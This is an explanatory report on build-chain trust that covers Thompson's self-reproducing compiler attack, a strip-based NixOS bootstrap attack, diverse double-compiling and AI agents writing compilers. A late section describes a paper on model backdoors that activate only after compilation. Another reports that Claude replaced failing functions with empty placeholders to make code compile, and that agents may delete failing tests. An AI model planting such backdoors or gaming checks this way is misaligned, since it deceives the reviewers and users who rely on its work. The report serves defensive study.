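The second rule requires the inserted code to contain a complete copy of itself. Programmers know how to do this from the old puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source. The program stores its text as data, with a gap where the data belongs. It then prints the text, filling the gap with the same data.

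The table follows the attack from a clean compiler through three generations. The source of login is clean throughout.

| Generation | Compiler source | Compiled by | Resulting compiler binary | Login program it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | An earlier clean binary | Clean | Clean |
| 1 | Contains both rules | Generation 0 | Applies both rules | Accepts the extra password |
| 2 | Clean again | Generation 1 | Applies both rules | Accepts the extra password |
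| 3 | Clean | Generation 2 | Applies both rules | Accepts the extra password |

If Thompson had used only the first rule, generation 2 would have been clean, because the generation 1 compiler would have compiled its own source normally. With both rules, anyone who recompiles the compiler from clean source gets another compromised binary.

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) points out that the attacker no longer needs the modified source once generation 1 exists. A reviewer could therefore catch the attack in the source only before then, and not at all if the attacker compiles generation 1 privately and installs only the binary.

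#### Running the original code

Cox asked Thompson for the original code, which nobody had done before, and ran it in a simulation of 1970s Unix (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, 2023). The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

The code works on the text of a program as the compiler reads it. When a line matches the place where login encrypts the typed password, the code adds a check for the extra password. When it finds certain lines from the compiler's source, it adds a copy of itself. It stays inactive if a programmer asks to see the processed text, because the additions would show there.

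Cox's clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the compromised one 12,918. He installed the compromised compiler, then used it to recompile both the compiler and login from clean source. The new compiler was still 12,918 bytes long, and he could log in as the administrator with the extra password.

Cox also made a small version for the modern Go compiler that changes the message printed by a simple test program. This version also survived a reinstallation from clean source. Replacing text as the compiler read it was enough, though he had expected to need complicated changes deep inside the compiler.

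According to Cox, Thompson tried his compiler on real users by getting the PWB group at Bell Labs to copy it, and the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug added an extra byte to a piece of stored text in every generation. The group eventually broke the self-copying and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found out what had been wrong. Without the bug, the size would have stayed constant, as it did in Cox's simulation.

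#### What the invoice company would see

Suppose someone has compromised the C compiler that the invoice service uses for its PDF code by adding a rule that inserts a back door into that code. The reviewer has approved C1, the team has pinned the compiler by digest, and the provenance accurately names this compiler.

A rebuild on a clean machine would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but it doesn't expose a compromised compiler, because the clean machine downloads the same compiler and produces D1 again. Compiling the compiler from source first doesn't help if the compromised binary compiles it. The rebuilders need a tool with a different history, which is the idea behind diverse double-compiling.

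### The same attack without a compiler

In July 2026, Sharma, Malka, Monperrus, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann published a version of this attack that uses strip instead of a compiler, and Sharma (2026) presented it in October. A compiler seems the obvious place for such an attack because it turns source into machine code.

A finished program may contain symbols, such as function names, that programmers use to find errors but users don't need. The strip tool removes them to make the file smaller. It never reads or writes source code.

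The researchers attacked the bootstrap of NixOS, the process that builds the distribution's basic tools. Like other Linux distributions, NixOS needs working tools before it can compile anything, so it starts with a set of ready-made binaries called the bootstrap seed. It uses the seed to build new tools from source, then uses those to build further copies, until it has a standard set that no longer refers to the seed.

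In the researchers' threat model, the attacker has replaced one file in the seed, the strip binary. All source code, build recipes and dependency records are genuine, and so is the compiler. The attack then spreads as follows:

1. The tampered strip does its normal job, but also adds a small piece of code, the payload, to every suitable program it processes.
2. NixOS compiles a new strip from clean source and passes the finished program to the old strip, which adds the payload.
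3. The payload checks the name of the program it is in. In a program called strip, it adds the payload to every program that this copy processes. In any other program, it does whatever the attacker wants.
4. The new strip replaces the old one and infects the next copy.

The tampered file drops out of NixOS's list of dependencies, but its descendant stays in the standard set of tools. Someone who examined only that final list would find a `strip` program that NixOS had built from clean source.

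| | Thompson's compiler | Tampered strip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal job | Turns source into a program | Removes symbols from a finished program |
| How it recognizes its own successor | Lines in the source | The program's file name |
| How it reaches its successor | It compiles the next compiler | It processes the next strip |
| What it can alter | Programs in the language it compiles | Suitable programs in any language |

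#### Results on NixOS

The researchers started with the tampered seed and built the graphical installer, a complete system with a desktop. The test payload only printed a message when a program started. The build finished without errors and contained 1,199 package outputs, the units into which NixOS divides its software. Of the 3,791 programs a user could run from the command line, 3,790 printed the message, including programs written in C, C++, Python, Rust, Go and Lua.

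The one exception was the web browser Firefox, whose build recipe disables strip. This suggests that a distribution could easily defend against a compromised strip by not running it, since the symbols it removes make a program larger but don't stop it from working. The distribution's other build tools could still carry the attack.

The researchers also ran NixOS's functional tests for the installer, which start a full virtual machine, operate desktop programs and install NixOS from scratch. No test failed. This is strong evidence that the payload did not disrupt ordinary use, but the tests were not designed to find hidden code, and a program can pass them all while also doing something extra.

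### Which other tools could do this

The researchers give three conditions for a build tool that can carry such an attack:

1. The build relies on a ready-made copy before compiling the tool from source.
2. The earlier copy modifies the newly built one.
3. The modified copy does the same job in later builds.

They found close to forty utilities that the NixOS build calls directly by name. The table shows how some of them compare with strip.

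| Tool | Normal job | Ready-made copy used first | Modifies its successor | Successor does the same later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strip | Removes symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patchelf | Changes where a program looks for its libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| install, cp | Copy finished programs into place | Yes | Depends on the package | Depends on the package |
| make | Runs the build commands | Yes | No | No |
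| tar, gzip, xz | Unpack archives | Yes | No | No |

patchelf meets all three conditions, but the researchers did not build an attack with it. install and cp are less certain candidates because each package's own installation commands determine whether they handle the new copy. The search also left out tools that packages call through their own build files, so the real list may be longer.

The three conditions are most useful for finding tools that modify programs as part of their normal work, but a tool that fails the second condition isn't necessarily safe. A tampered tar, which normally only unpacks archives, could alter source files while unpacking them, including the source of the next tar. A tampered make could run commands that nobody wrote in the build file. Such tools would have to go well beyond their normal jobs, which might make the tampering easier to notice.

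### How far the experiment reaches

In the experiment, the researchers assumed that someone had already put a tampered strip into the seed. They did not test the hardest part of the attack, which is getting it past the NixOS developers.

In *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, a NixOS forum thread from 2024, a participant suggested having a bot merge most changes but refuse changes to the seed files unless at least three members of a particular team had approved them. This would make it harder for one person to replace the seed, but the three reviewers still couldn't read the binaries, so they would need to rebuild them with tools that did not come from the suspect seed.

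The experiment also covered only one revision of one distribution, NixOS, on 64-bit x86 processors. Some distributions don't use strip by default, and their bootstraps work differently. The prototype could not infect shared libraries such as liblzma, which carried the xz backdoor, though the researchers say the method could be extended beyond this limit. They expect the same pattern to work wherever an earlier copy of a tool modifies its replacement, but they have not yet demonstrated it on other distributions.

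The payload was easy to find because the researchers gave it a telltale label as well as the printed message. They also infected every program they could to measure the attack's reach. A real attacker could infect only strip itself and wait, perhaps for years, until strip processed one chosen program, which would leave far fewer altered files to find.

#### Is strip a new kind of carrier?

Thompson said in his lecture that he could have chosen "any program-handling program" for his trusting-trust attack, and named assemblers, loaders and processor microcode as examples. He expected attacks at these lower levels to be harder to detect. The researchers present their work as a correction to the common view that only compilers can carry such an attack, a view Thompson did not hold. The strip attack's way of spreading, by adding itself to program files, isn't new either, because old computer viruses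 did the same.

The experiment adds evidence that the attack works through the whole bootstrap of a real distribution, and it measures how much software the attack can reach. It also gives defenders a reason to examine more than the compiler, because a team that has carefully compared two compilers may still have used the same tampered `strip` on both results.

Ordinary malware on the build machine could do much of the same damage by waiting in the background and altering each finished program. But a build system that creates a fresh environment for every job would remove that malware afterwards. Each new environment would still include the tampered strip, because strip is one of the tools the build is supposed to use.

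### Surviving changes to the tools

Some programmers don't worry about the trusting-trust attack because they consider it too difficult to carry out. The hidden code has to recognize future versions of its targets and alter them correctly without breaking anything else, even though the attacker can't know how developers will change the source.

An attack like Thompson's is hard to sustain because it depends on finding particular lines in the compiler's source. If a developer had rewritten one of those lines, the second rule would have stopped working and the next compiler would have been clean, even if nobody had discovered the attack.

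Suppose each new release has a probability r of changing something the attack depends on, independently of earlier releases. The chance that the attack survives n releases is then

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.1, the attack has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 releases. With r = 0.02, the chance is about 67%. Nobody has measured r for a real compiler, and an attacker would choose lines that rarely change. An attacker who still has access could also install an updated version of the attack when the old one stops working.

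Cox explains that the Go developers have never required their compiler to compile itself. They build each version with an earlier release, so anyone can start with Go 1.4, which was written in C, and build each later version in turn. If an attacker had added code only to a later binary, the compilers rebuilt this way would not contain it. A compromised C compiler could still add malicious code to Go 1.4, but that code would have to persist through every later release.

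The tampered strip is less sensitive to changes in source code because it never reads any. It depends on the format of finished programs and on the name "strip", both of which change much less often than a compiler's source. Even if developers rewrote strip completely, the old copy would still infect the new one if the file kept its name and a suitable format. Renaming the file would stop this prototype, but an attacker could use a better way to recognize strip.

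The way NixOS builds its tools also helps the attacker. When the developers update strip, they build the new version through the bootstrap again, starting from the seed. A tampered seed can therefore infect each new version directly, so the infection doesn't have to pass from one version to the next. The attack ends if the developers replace the seed with clean binaries, but if they build the new seed with infected tools, it may be infected too.

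The researchers tested only one bootstrap, so they have no direct evidence of how long their attack would last. Their design avoids the main weakness of Thompson's, and it could plausibly survive for years in a distribution that rarely changes its seed. Testing the same tampered seed against several years of NixOS revisions would give better evidence.

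## Verifying compilers and build tools

Independent rebuilders can't expose a compromised C compiler that they all use, and if one of them switches to another compiler, its output no longer matches the others' byte for byte. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by testing the compiler itself. The invoice company compiles the compiler's source twice.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Henry Spencer posted the idea of diverse double-compiling in a few sentences in 1998. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) worked out its assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and tried it on real compilers.

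Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, the developers made A by compiling S with an earlier compiler and then compiling S again with the result. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Use A to compile S. The result should be identical to A. A compromised compiler passes this test too, but a failure shows that the company doesn't yet control all the build inputs.
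2. Use T to compile S. Call the result N1.
3. Use N1 to compile S again. Call the result N2.
4. Compare N2 with A, byte for byte.

N1 differs from A because T generates different machine instructions, but both are translations of S, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a small program that prints the result of 2+2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. A compiler's output is another program, so N1 and A should produce the same program when each compiles S. If A has not been tampered with, compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with N1 should too.

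| Step | If A is clean | If A contains Thompson's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| A compiles S | A | A |
| T compiles S | N1, which does the same job as A | N1, a clean compiler |
| N1 compiles S | N2, identical to A | N2, a clean compiler that differs from A |

If a different compiler built A, the company also needs that compiler's source. For example, if version 4 of a compiler built version 5, the company tests version 5 by using T to compile version 4's source, then using the result to compile version 5's source. Someone then has to review both sources. The same approach works when two compilers depend on each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

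Replacing A with T might leave programmers with a slow compiler or without features they need. An attacker would also have to compromise only T, whereas the comparison requires them to compromise both A and T in ways that lead to the same bytes.

### What the test assumes

A match is only meaningful under several conditions:

- Neither T nor the machine that runs the test contains an attack that affects the result. Wheeler calls such a compiler "trusted", but only in this narrow sense. T may have bugs, and may even contain malicious code aimed at other programs.
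- T interprets the language the way S requires, including any nonstandard features that S uses.
- The compiler that S describes always produces the same output from the same input.
- The company has the real A and S, and its comparison program works honestly. A compromised operating system could run one compiler and show a clean copy to anyone who reads the file. Wheeler suggests shutting the system down and reading the file directly from the disk.

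The company must also review S, because a match shows only that A is a faithful translation of S. An attacker can exploit gaps in this review by adding malicious code to the source of version 2 and removing it in version 3. If the version 2 binary builds version 3, the new binary may be compromised even though its source is clean. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends testing every release before anyone compiles with it.

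### What the proof establishes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software. He proved that if the assumptions hold and N2 equals A, then A corresponds exactly to S. This means A always behaves as S specifies, provided the machine running it works correctly.

Wheeler also proved that a compiler that has not been tampered with will pass under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one condition is false, but not which one. Somebody may have tampered with A, or the developers may have forgotten to record a compiler setting. A further proof makes the method easier to apply when the history of the older compiler is known. Wheeler's *Dissertation Errata for "Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling"* (2019) lists only errors he considers trivial.

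No proof of this kind can establish that a particular T is free of relevant attacks. For this reason, a reader in an LWN discussion, *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), objected to the word "Fully" in the dissertation's title. The objection to the title is fair, but the dissertation's text is more careful. Wheeler writes that if nobody has proved T trustworthy, a passed test is not a mathematical proof but "more like a legal one".

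He thinks the defender has the advantage, because an attacker usually can't know which compiler will serve as T and would have to compromise many in advance. A company could also write a simple compiler for the purpose and keep it secret. This works well for a small compiler, but only a handful of existing compilers can compile the source of a large modern one, so an attacker could guess the likely candidates. As with independent rebuilders, repeating the test with several compilers helps until the main risk is a flaw they share.

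### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler published his first test in 2005, on the small C compiler tcc with GCC as T. N2 did not match A at first. After a long search, he found two faults in tcc, neither malicious. It mishandled a conversion between number formats, which made it choose longer instructions than necessary. It also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes without setting the last two, which kept whatever was there before. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the binaries matched.

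He then tested two small Lisp compilers by another researcher, Goerigk, one of which contained a trusting-trust attack. N2 matched the clean compiler's binary but not the compromised one. The extra code in the compromised binary referred to a login program, which a compiler has no good reason to look for.

GCC was a much harder test because of its size. Wheeler and a colleague, Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the GCC binary in Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the compiler. Wheeler therefore built his own A from the source of GCC 3.0.4, starting with Fedora's newer GCC. For T he used Intel's C compiler, which a different organization had developed from different source code. He could not use several newer versions of GCC because Intel's compiler could not easily compile them.

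Some obstacles were ordinary differences between builds, such as GCC storing the path of its build folder in the binary, so Wheeler had to use the same path on both sides. More seriously, GCC's build process did not recompile everything in the second round, contrary to its documentation. It skipped one internal library, so the final compiler still contained code from the compiler that had started the process, which was Fedora's GCC on one side and Intel's compiler on the other. When Wheeler forced a full rebuild, the C compiler's files matched exactly.

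This showed that the method works on a large, widely used compiler. It is also some evidence that Fedora's GCC had not inserted malicious code into version 3.0.4, although an attacker might have targeted only newer versions. The test did not cover the assembler, the linker or the standard library, which Wheeler treated as separate from the compiler.

### The Go toolchain

Go's developers publish a prebuilt toolchain for each version, and since version 1.21 the go command has automatically downloaded a newer toolchain when a program needs one. Many programmers dislike the idea of running a downloaded compiler, because Google, or someone who compromised Google, could put a back door in it.

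*I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) describes a service that Ayer runs to check these downloads. Whenever a new toolchain appears in Go's public checksum database, the service builds the same version from source and compares the digests. By 29 October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0, for every operating system and processor type that Go supports.

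Because the Go compiler is itself a Go program, Ayer also needed a starting compiler that did not come from Google as a binary. He built one in three steps:

1. A C compiler builds Go 1.4.3.
2. Go 1.4.3 builds Go 1.17.13.
3. Go 1.17.13 builds Go 1.20.14.

Ayer repeated this process on Debian and Amazon Linux, using both GCC and Clang, another C compiler, and got the same bytes every time. The service uses the resulting Go 1.20.14 to build versions 1.21 to 1.23. For later versions, it starts with a downloaded toolchain that it has already reproduced.

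Ayer's check is close to diverse double-compiling. Google's toolchain is the suspect binary A, and the compiler Ayer built by way of C takes the place of N1. If GCC had inserted a self-copying attack into Go 1.4.3, the builds that started with Clang would normally have produced different bytes. Ayer thinks the result makes a back door from the compiler "vanishingly unlikely". The result is strong evidence against an attack in only one of the C compilers, but weaker evidence against an attack in something the builds share. Both operating systems use the Linux kernel, and the two compilers may share a linker or an ancestor.

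The comparison needed a few exceptions. Google signs its macOS toolchains with a private key, so Ayer's service removes the signatures before comparing. Google wrote the code that removes them, and Ayer at first did not understand it well enough to rule out that it might also remove a back door. He later learned enough about the file format to be confident in the code.

Google could also give Ayer's service different source code than it gives everyone else. The service publishes the digest of each source archive it builds, so others can compare it with the digest of their own copy. Filippo Valsorda suggested that the service instead build from Go's git repository and publish the commit hashes, since many Go developers already have the repository and could check the hashes fairly easily.

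### Does the method catch a tampered strip?

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that infected NixOS through `strip`. It argues that diverse double-compiling would miss the attack because that technique varies the compiler but not a tool like `strip`, so the tampered copy is present on both sides of the comparison.

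This is true if the company changes only the compiler. Suppose it tests the C compiler on NixOS with Clang as T, but runs NixOS's tampered strip on every result. Strip adds its payload to N1 and N2, just as it did to A, so N2 matches A.

The company can replace `strip` as well, and the dissertation supports this. Wheeler warns that an attack could be in an assembler, a linker or the operating system. He lets the tester redefine "the compiler" as all the programs under suspicion, which could include everything that runs on the machine. He also recommends running the test on a different operating system and processor.

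For strip, the wider test would work like this:

1. Define S as the source of the compiler, assembler, linker, strip and any other build tool under suspicion. A is the set of binaries that NixOS made from this source.
2. Build S on another distribution, using that distribution's own compiler and strip. The result, N1, is a complete set of tools that no NixOS binary has touched.
3. Use only the tools in N1 to build S again, with the same settings that NixOS used. This gives N2.
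4. Compare N2 with A.

In step 3, the tester has to replace the seed with N1, because the normal NixOS build would fetch the tampered seed and infect N2 too. N2 then lacks the payload that the NixOS binaries contain, so the two don't match.

Malka and colleagues are right that the method, as usually applied, leaves out the tools around the compiler, as Wheeler's own GCC experiment did. But they are wrong if they mean that it can't cover strip. Including such tools takes more work, because every program tested has to build repeatably and produce the same result whichever system started the process. Wheeler left a test of a whole operating system for future work. Testing the compiler together with the few tools that modify finished programs would be a sensible intermediate step.

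### Starting from a few hundred bytes

The company can also reduce the number of prebuilt binaries it has to trust. The seed that the researchers attacked contained roughly twenty programs. In 2021, the uncompressed seed for NixOS on ordinary PCs was about 130 megabytes, too much for anyone to check by hand.

GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, starts with a seed that Malka and colleagues put at a few hundred bytes, and which was 357 bytes when Guix announced this bootstrap in 2023. nixpkgs has a similar chain. A comment in code merged by Ericson, a nixpkgs developer, describes a 256-byte file as the only precompiled binary in that chain. Written in hexadecimal, the file is 512 digits long and fits on one printed page.

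The seed is a program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Given "48 69", it writes the two bytes that spell "Hi". It ignores comments, so programmers can explain what each group of digits does. The source of hex0 is a commented list of its own bytes, and someone who knows the processor's instructions can check the whole program by hand.

Everything else comes from source code in stages:

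1. hex0 builds a slightly better version of itself that understands labels, so programmers no longer have to calculate the distance of every jump.
2. The improved tool builds a simple assembler.
3. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of C.
4. This compiler builds GNU Mes, which includes an interpreter for the language Scheme and a C compiler written in Scheme.
5. Mes builds tcc, the compiler in Wheeler's first test.
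6. tcc builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones.

The seed contains no strip program, so an attacker can't replace strip there. The first copy of strip is built from source, using tools that were also built from source.

live-bootstrap, a separate project, follows a similar path to a complete Linux system. It also refuses to use generated files such as configure scripts unless it has regenerated them from their own source. The xz attacker activated the backdoor through the configuration files in the release archive, so this rule closes off another place to hide code.

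A short chain protects only the packages built from it. NixOS's *Bootstrap files*, an undated guide for developers, says that most packages in nixpkgs are based on an archive containing a compiler toolchain and other tools. It requires these files to come from the project's build servers, so that they match code in the repository. NixOS developers have been working on replacing this archive with the small seed, so a team should check which one its nixpkgs revision uses.

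#### What still has to be trusted

Even with the 256-byte seed, other programs are already running when the bootstrap starts. In nixpkgs, the Nix package manager downloads the first source files and, since the change Ericson merged, also unpacks them. It compares the result with a recorded digest, but a compromised Nix could alter the files and skip the comparison.

The operating system's kernel could do the same, because every program reads and writes files through it. live-bootstrap can avoid relying on an existing kernel by starting the machine with a tiny one, whose source is also hexadecimal text, and then building larger kernels. Users still have to trust the machine's built-in startup software and its processor.

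Wheeler considered extending his method to processors but found this would be very difficult. Two chips of the same design have small physical differences, so "identical" is hard to define, and checking the circuits might require an electron microscope. Manufacturers often keep the final layout secret, even from the designers. A successful test would also cover only the chip tested. It is easier to run the bootstrap on processors from different manufacturers and compare the results.

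The early source code also needs review. A person can read the source of hex0 in an afternoon, but the old version of GCC is far longer, and few programmers have a reason to look at it today. A back door there would pass into later compilers even though every binary came from source. Diverse double-compiling can help detect one. If a GCC built from the small seed and a GCC built with another distribution's compiler both compile the same GCC source into identical binaries, an attacker would have needed to put the same back door in both compilers' histories to avoid detection.

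### Proofs that compilation preserves meaning

Diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler's binary matches its source, but the source may still contain mistakes that change what the compiled programs do. Researchers have therefore tried to prove that compiled programs keep the meaning of their source. Silva and Pereira explain that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same. Each method therefore has to limit what it tries to prove.

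| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler, such as CompCert | The compiler's method of translation preserves the meaning of the programs it covers | Tampering with the compiler's own binary |
| Translation validation | One particular compilation preserved the program's meaning | Steps that the validator doesn't cover |
| Proof-carrying code | A program obeys a stated rule, such as never reading beyond the end of a list | Malicious behavior that the rule allows |
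| Charon | A low-level program contains the statements of its source and nothing else | Most of the C language |

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof verified by Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The proof establishes that if the source program follows the rules of C, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source allows. For the invoice service's PDF code, this would rule out a CompCert bug that silently drops a safety check.

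But the proof concerns CompCert's source. Other tools have to turn that source into a binary, and a compromised tool could insert Thompson's two rules. Silva and Pereira point out that this would void all of CompCert's guarantees. Wheeler's method complements the proof because it can test the compiler that builds CompCert.

Translation validation checks the result of each compilation instead of the compiler. Suppose the compiler replaces "quantity × 2" with "quantity + quantity" because addition is faster. The validator tries to prove that both give the same answer for every possible quantity. If it succeeds, nobody has to trust the compiler for that step. If it fails, the compiler may have made a mistake, or the change may be correct but too complicated for the validator to prove. The validator is also a program, so someone still has to trust its binary.

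#### Charon's certificates

Silva and Pereira designed Charon, an experimental compiler, to simplify this check. It uses a short list of rules to calculate one number from the source and another from the compiled program. If the numbers are equal, the compiled program contains all the source's statements, in the same order, and nothing more.

The numbers use a method that the logician Kurt Gödel invented. Each position in a program gets a prime number (2, 3, 5 and so on), and each kind of symbol gets an exponent. In their example, "a" has the exponent 4, "+" has 3, and "b" has 7. The expression "a + b" then becomes

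2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

Changing the order to "b + a" gives

2⁷ × 3³ × 5⁴ = 2,160,000

Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so anyone can recover the expression from the number. Charon assigns the exponent 19 to both a "return" statement in the source and the pair of machine-like instructions that carry it out. If a compromised compiler added instructions that accept an extra password, those instructions would add factors to the compiled program's number, which would no longer match the source's number.

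The number grows exponentially with the length of the program, so Charon stores it as a list of factors, which grows only linearly. Two teams could also write separate programs to calculate the numbers and compare their answers directly, which is much easier than comparing the output of two compilers.

Charon is still far from replacing an ordinary compiler. It covers enough of C for a small language for cryptographic code, but not pointer arithmetic or recursive functions. It outputs an intermediate form based on RISC-V instructions, with an unlimited number of registers that no real processor has. Ordinary compilers also speed up programs by removing and rearranging statements, which would probably make the numbers differ even when the program's behavior stays the same.

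### An honest compiler can change a model

A compiler for AI models can change what a model does even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Suppose a team has tested and approved the weights of the model used by the invoice service's help assistant, then runs the model through a deep-learning compiler to make it faster. The compiler combines some of the model's calculations and reorders others.

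On paper, the order of an addition makes no difference. But computers store these numbers with limited precision and round the result of each step. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,217 is not available, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The same sum can therefore have two answers:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 as soon as the computer adds it.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218, because the computer adds the two 1s together first.

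Such differences rarely matter, but a model may contain a threshold between the two answers. If the assistant refuses a request when the answer is below 16,777,217 and allows it otherwise, the original and compiled models make opposite decisions.

The 2025 paper *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* shows that an attacker can build a model with a back door that works only after compilation, even when the compiler is official and unmodified. A particular pattern in the input has no effect on the original model but makes the compiled model give the attacker's chosen answer. Someone who tests only the original model therefore can't find the back door, even with the right pattern.

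Diverse double-compiling checks whether a compiler's binary matches its source, so it doesn't catch a compiler that matches its source but changes a model's behavior by rounding calculations differently. Rebuilding the model doesn't catch this either, since every rebuilder would get the same compiled model. A proof like CompCert's would require the compiler to preserve the rounding of every calculation, which would rule out many of the optimizations that make the model faster.

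The team should instead test the compiled model on the type of hardware that will run it, and record the compiled file's digest with the results. It needs to repeat the tests whenever the compiler, its settings or the hardware changes. These tests could still miss a back door, because the team doesn't know which pattern would trigger it, but they would at least cover the model that customers use.

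## AI agents that write compilers, build scripts and dependencies

People wrote the compilers that Thompson attacked and Wheeler tested. AI agents can now write a compiler in two weeks, or translate a large build tool into another language in eleven days, which is faster than anyone can read the result. If the invoice company builds its service with tools written this way, some of its approvals, rebuilds and compiler comparisons will be weaker evidence than before.

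### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment Carlini ran at Anthropic in early 2026. He had 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Each agent picked a task, worked on it in its own container and pushed the result to a shared repository without waiting for a person. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

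The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, thought it looked like a competent textbook implementation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It isn't a replacement for GCC. The programs it compiles are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

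The agents also relied on GCC in three ways:

- As a reference. When every agent got stuck on the same kernel bug, Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in its share.
- For one part of the kernel. Linux on ordinary PCs starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler needed more than 60, so it calls GCC instead.
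- For assembling and linking. The agents' own assembler and linker still had bugs, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

Using GCC as a reference made the test results more convincing, because a mistake that all 16 agents made would still show up as a broken kernel. But using GCC's assembler and linker meant that a compromise in either could still reach the finished program.

Carlini, a former penetration tester, writes that the experiment left him uneasy because people who see tests pass can easily assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

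### A build tool translated in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, and bundles and minifies code, so it would be part of the invoice team's toolchain if they used it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains how he had agents translate it from Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

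The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and agents worked out when the program should free each piece of memory.
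2. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version.
3. Two other agents compared it with the original and the guide, looking for reasons why it was wrong.
4. A fourth agent applied their corrections.
5. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read them. Sumner instead checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and enforcing the guide. He also read a lot of the code next to the Zig original and made sure the tests were really running.

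### What an approval of a million lines can mean

An approval like Sumner's covers the method, the test results and a sample of the code. It is like approving a script that renames a field in 300 files, except that a clean machine can't repeat the agents' work and check that the result matches byte for byte, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

Reading a random sample of files works well for finding systematic translation errors but badly for finding sabotage confined to one file. Suppose an engineer picks 145 of Bun's 1,448 translated files at random and reads them without missing anything. If the agents made the same kind of mistake in 30 files, the engineer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If someone has hidden a back door in a single file, the chance of finding it is only 10%.

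Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's developers had put an action inside a Zig "assert" statement, which checks an assumption. Zig carries out the action in every build, but release builds in Rust leave out the similar statement that Claude chose, including the action inside it. Debug builds still worked, and someone reading the two lines side by side would have seen little difference.

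The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, so approving the translation may well have been a good decision. But the reviewer should state what the approval covers, for example "I checked the method, read these 200 files and confirmed that the tests ran." Someone else can assess that statement, unlike an ordinary GitHub approval.

Sumner was confident enough to merge the translation in May, but not yet to release it in a new version of Bun. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nevertheless began using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) looked inside Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 source files, including Rust ones. Another programmer's test showed version number 1.4.0, which Bun had so far offered only as a preview. These are useful clues, but they don't tie the program's bytes to a revision that anyone approved.

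### When one agent writes the code, the tests and the build script

Tests are good evidence when they would fail if the code were wrong. Suppose the agent working on the invoice service interprets a "per customer" request limit as "per network address". It implements the limit that way, then writes a test in which one customer sends 101 requests from one address and the last should be rejected. The test passes, but it would also pass if the limit were correctly applied per customer, so it can't reveal the misunderstanding.

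The build script can also hide a fault. If the same agent has the script test a debug build but release an optimized one, the tests would miss a fault like the vanishing action in Bun. An agent told to fix a failed release might also remove the failing test from the list, since that may be the quickest way to get the build to finish. Similarly, during the translation of Bun, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders when Sumner asked it to get all the parts to compile. He stopped this by giving the reviewing agents a stricter rule.

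In both projects, the most convincing tests came from outside the agents' work. Carlini used existing compiler test suites and GCC. Bun's existing test suite was in TypeScript, so the agents could keep it while they replaced the program it tested. The suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The invoice team can do the same on a smaller scale by recording the digest of the existing tests before the agent starts, then running them from a copy the agent can't edit. The agent's new tests are still useful, but a reviewer should read them as part of the change, not as independent evidence for it.

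### Two compilers from the same model

Comparing two compilers written by different people is useful because the compilers are unlikely to have all the same mistakes. Two compilers written by the same model may have more mistakes in common.

For example, when a program compares −1 with an "unsigned" 1, C first converts −1 to a very large positive number, so it treats −1 as the larger of the two. A model that gets this rule wrong may get it wrong in every compiler it writes. If the invoice team builds the PDF code with two such compilers, both programs make the same wrong comparison, and the team finds no difference. The two programs would behave differently if the team built one of them with GCC.

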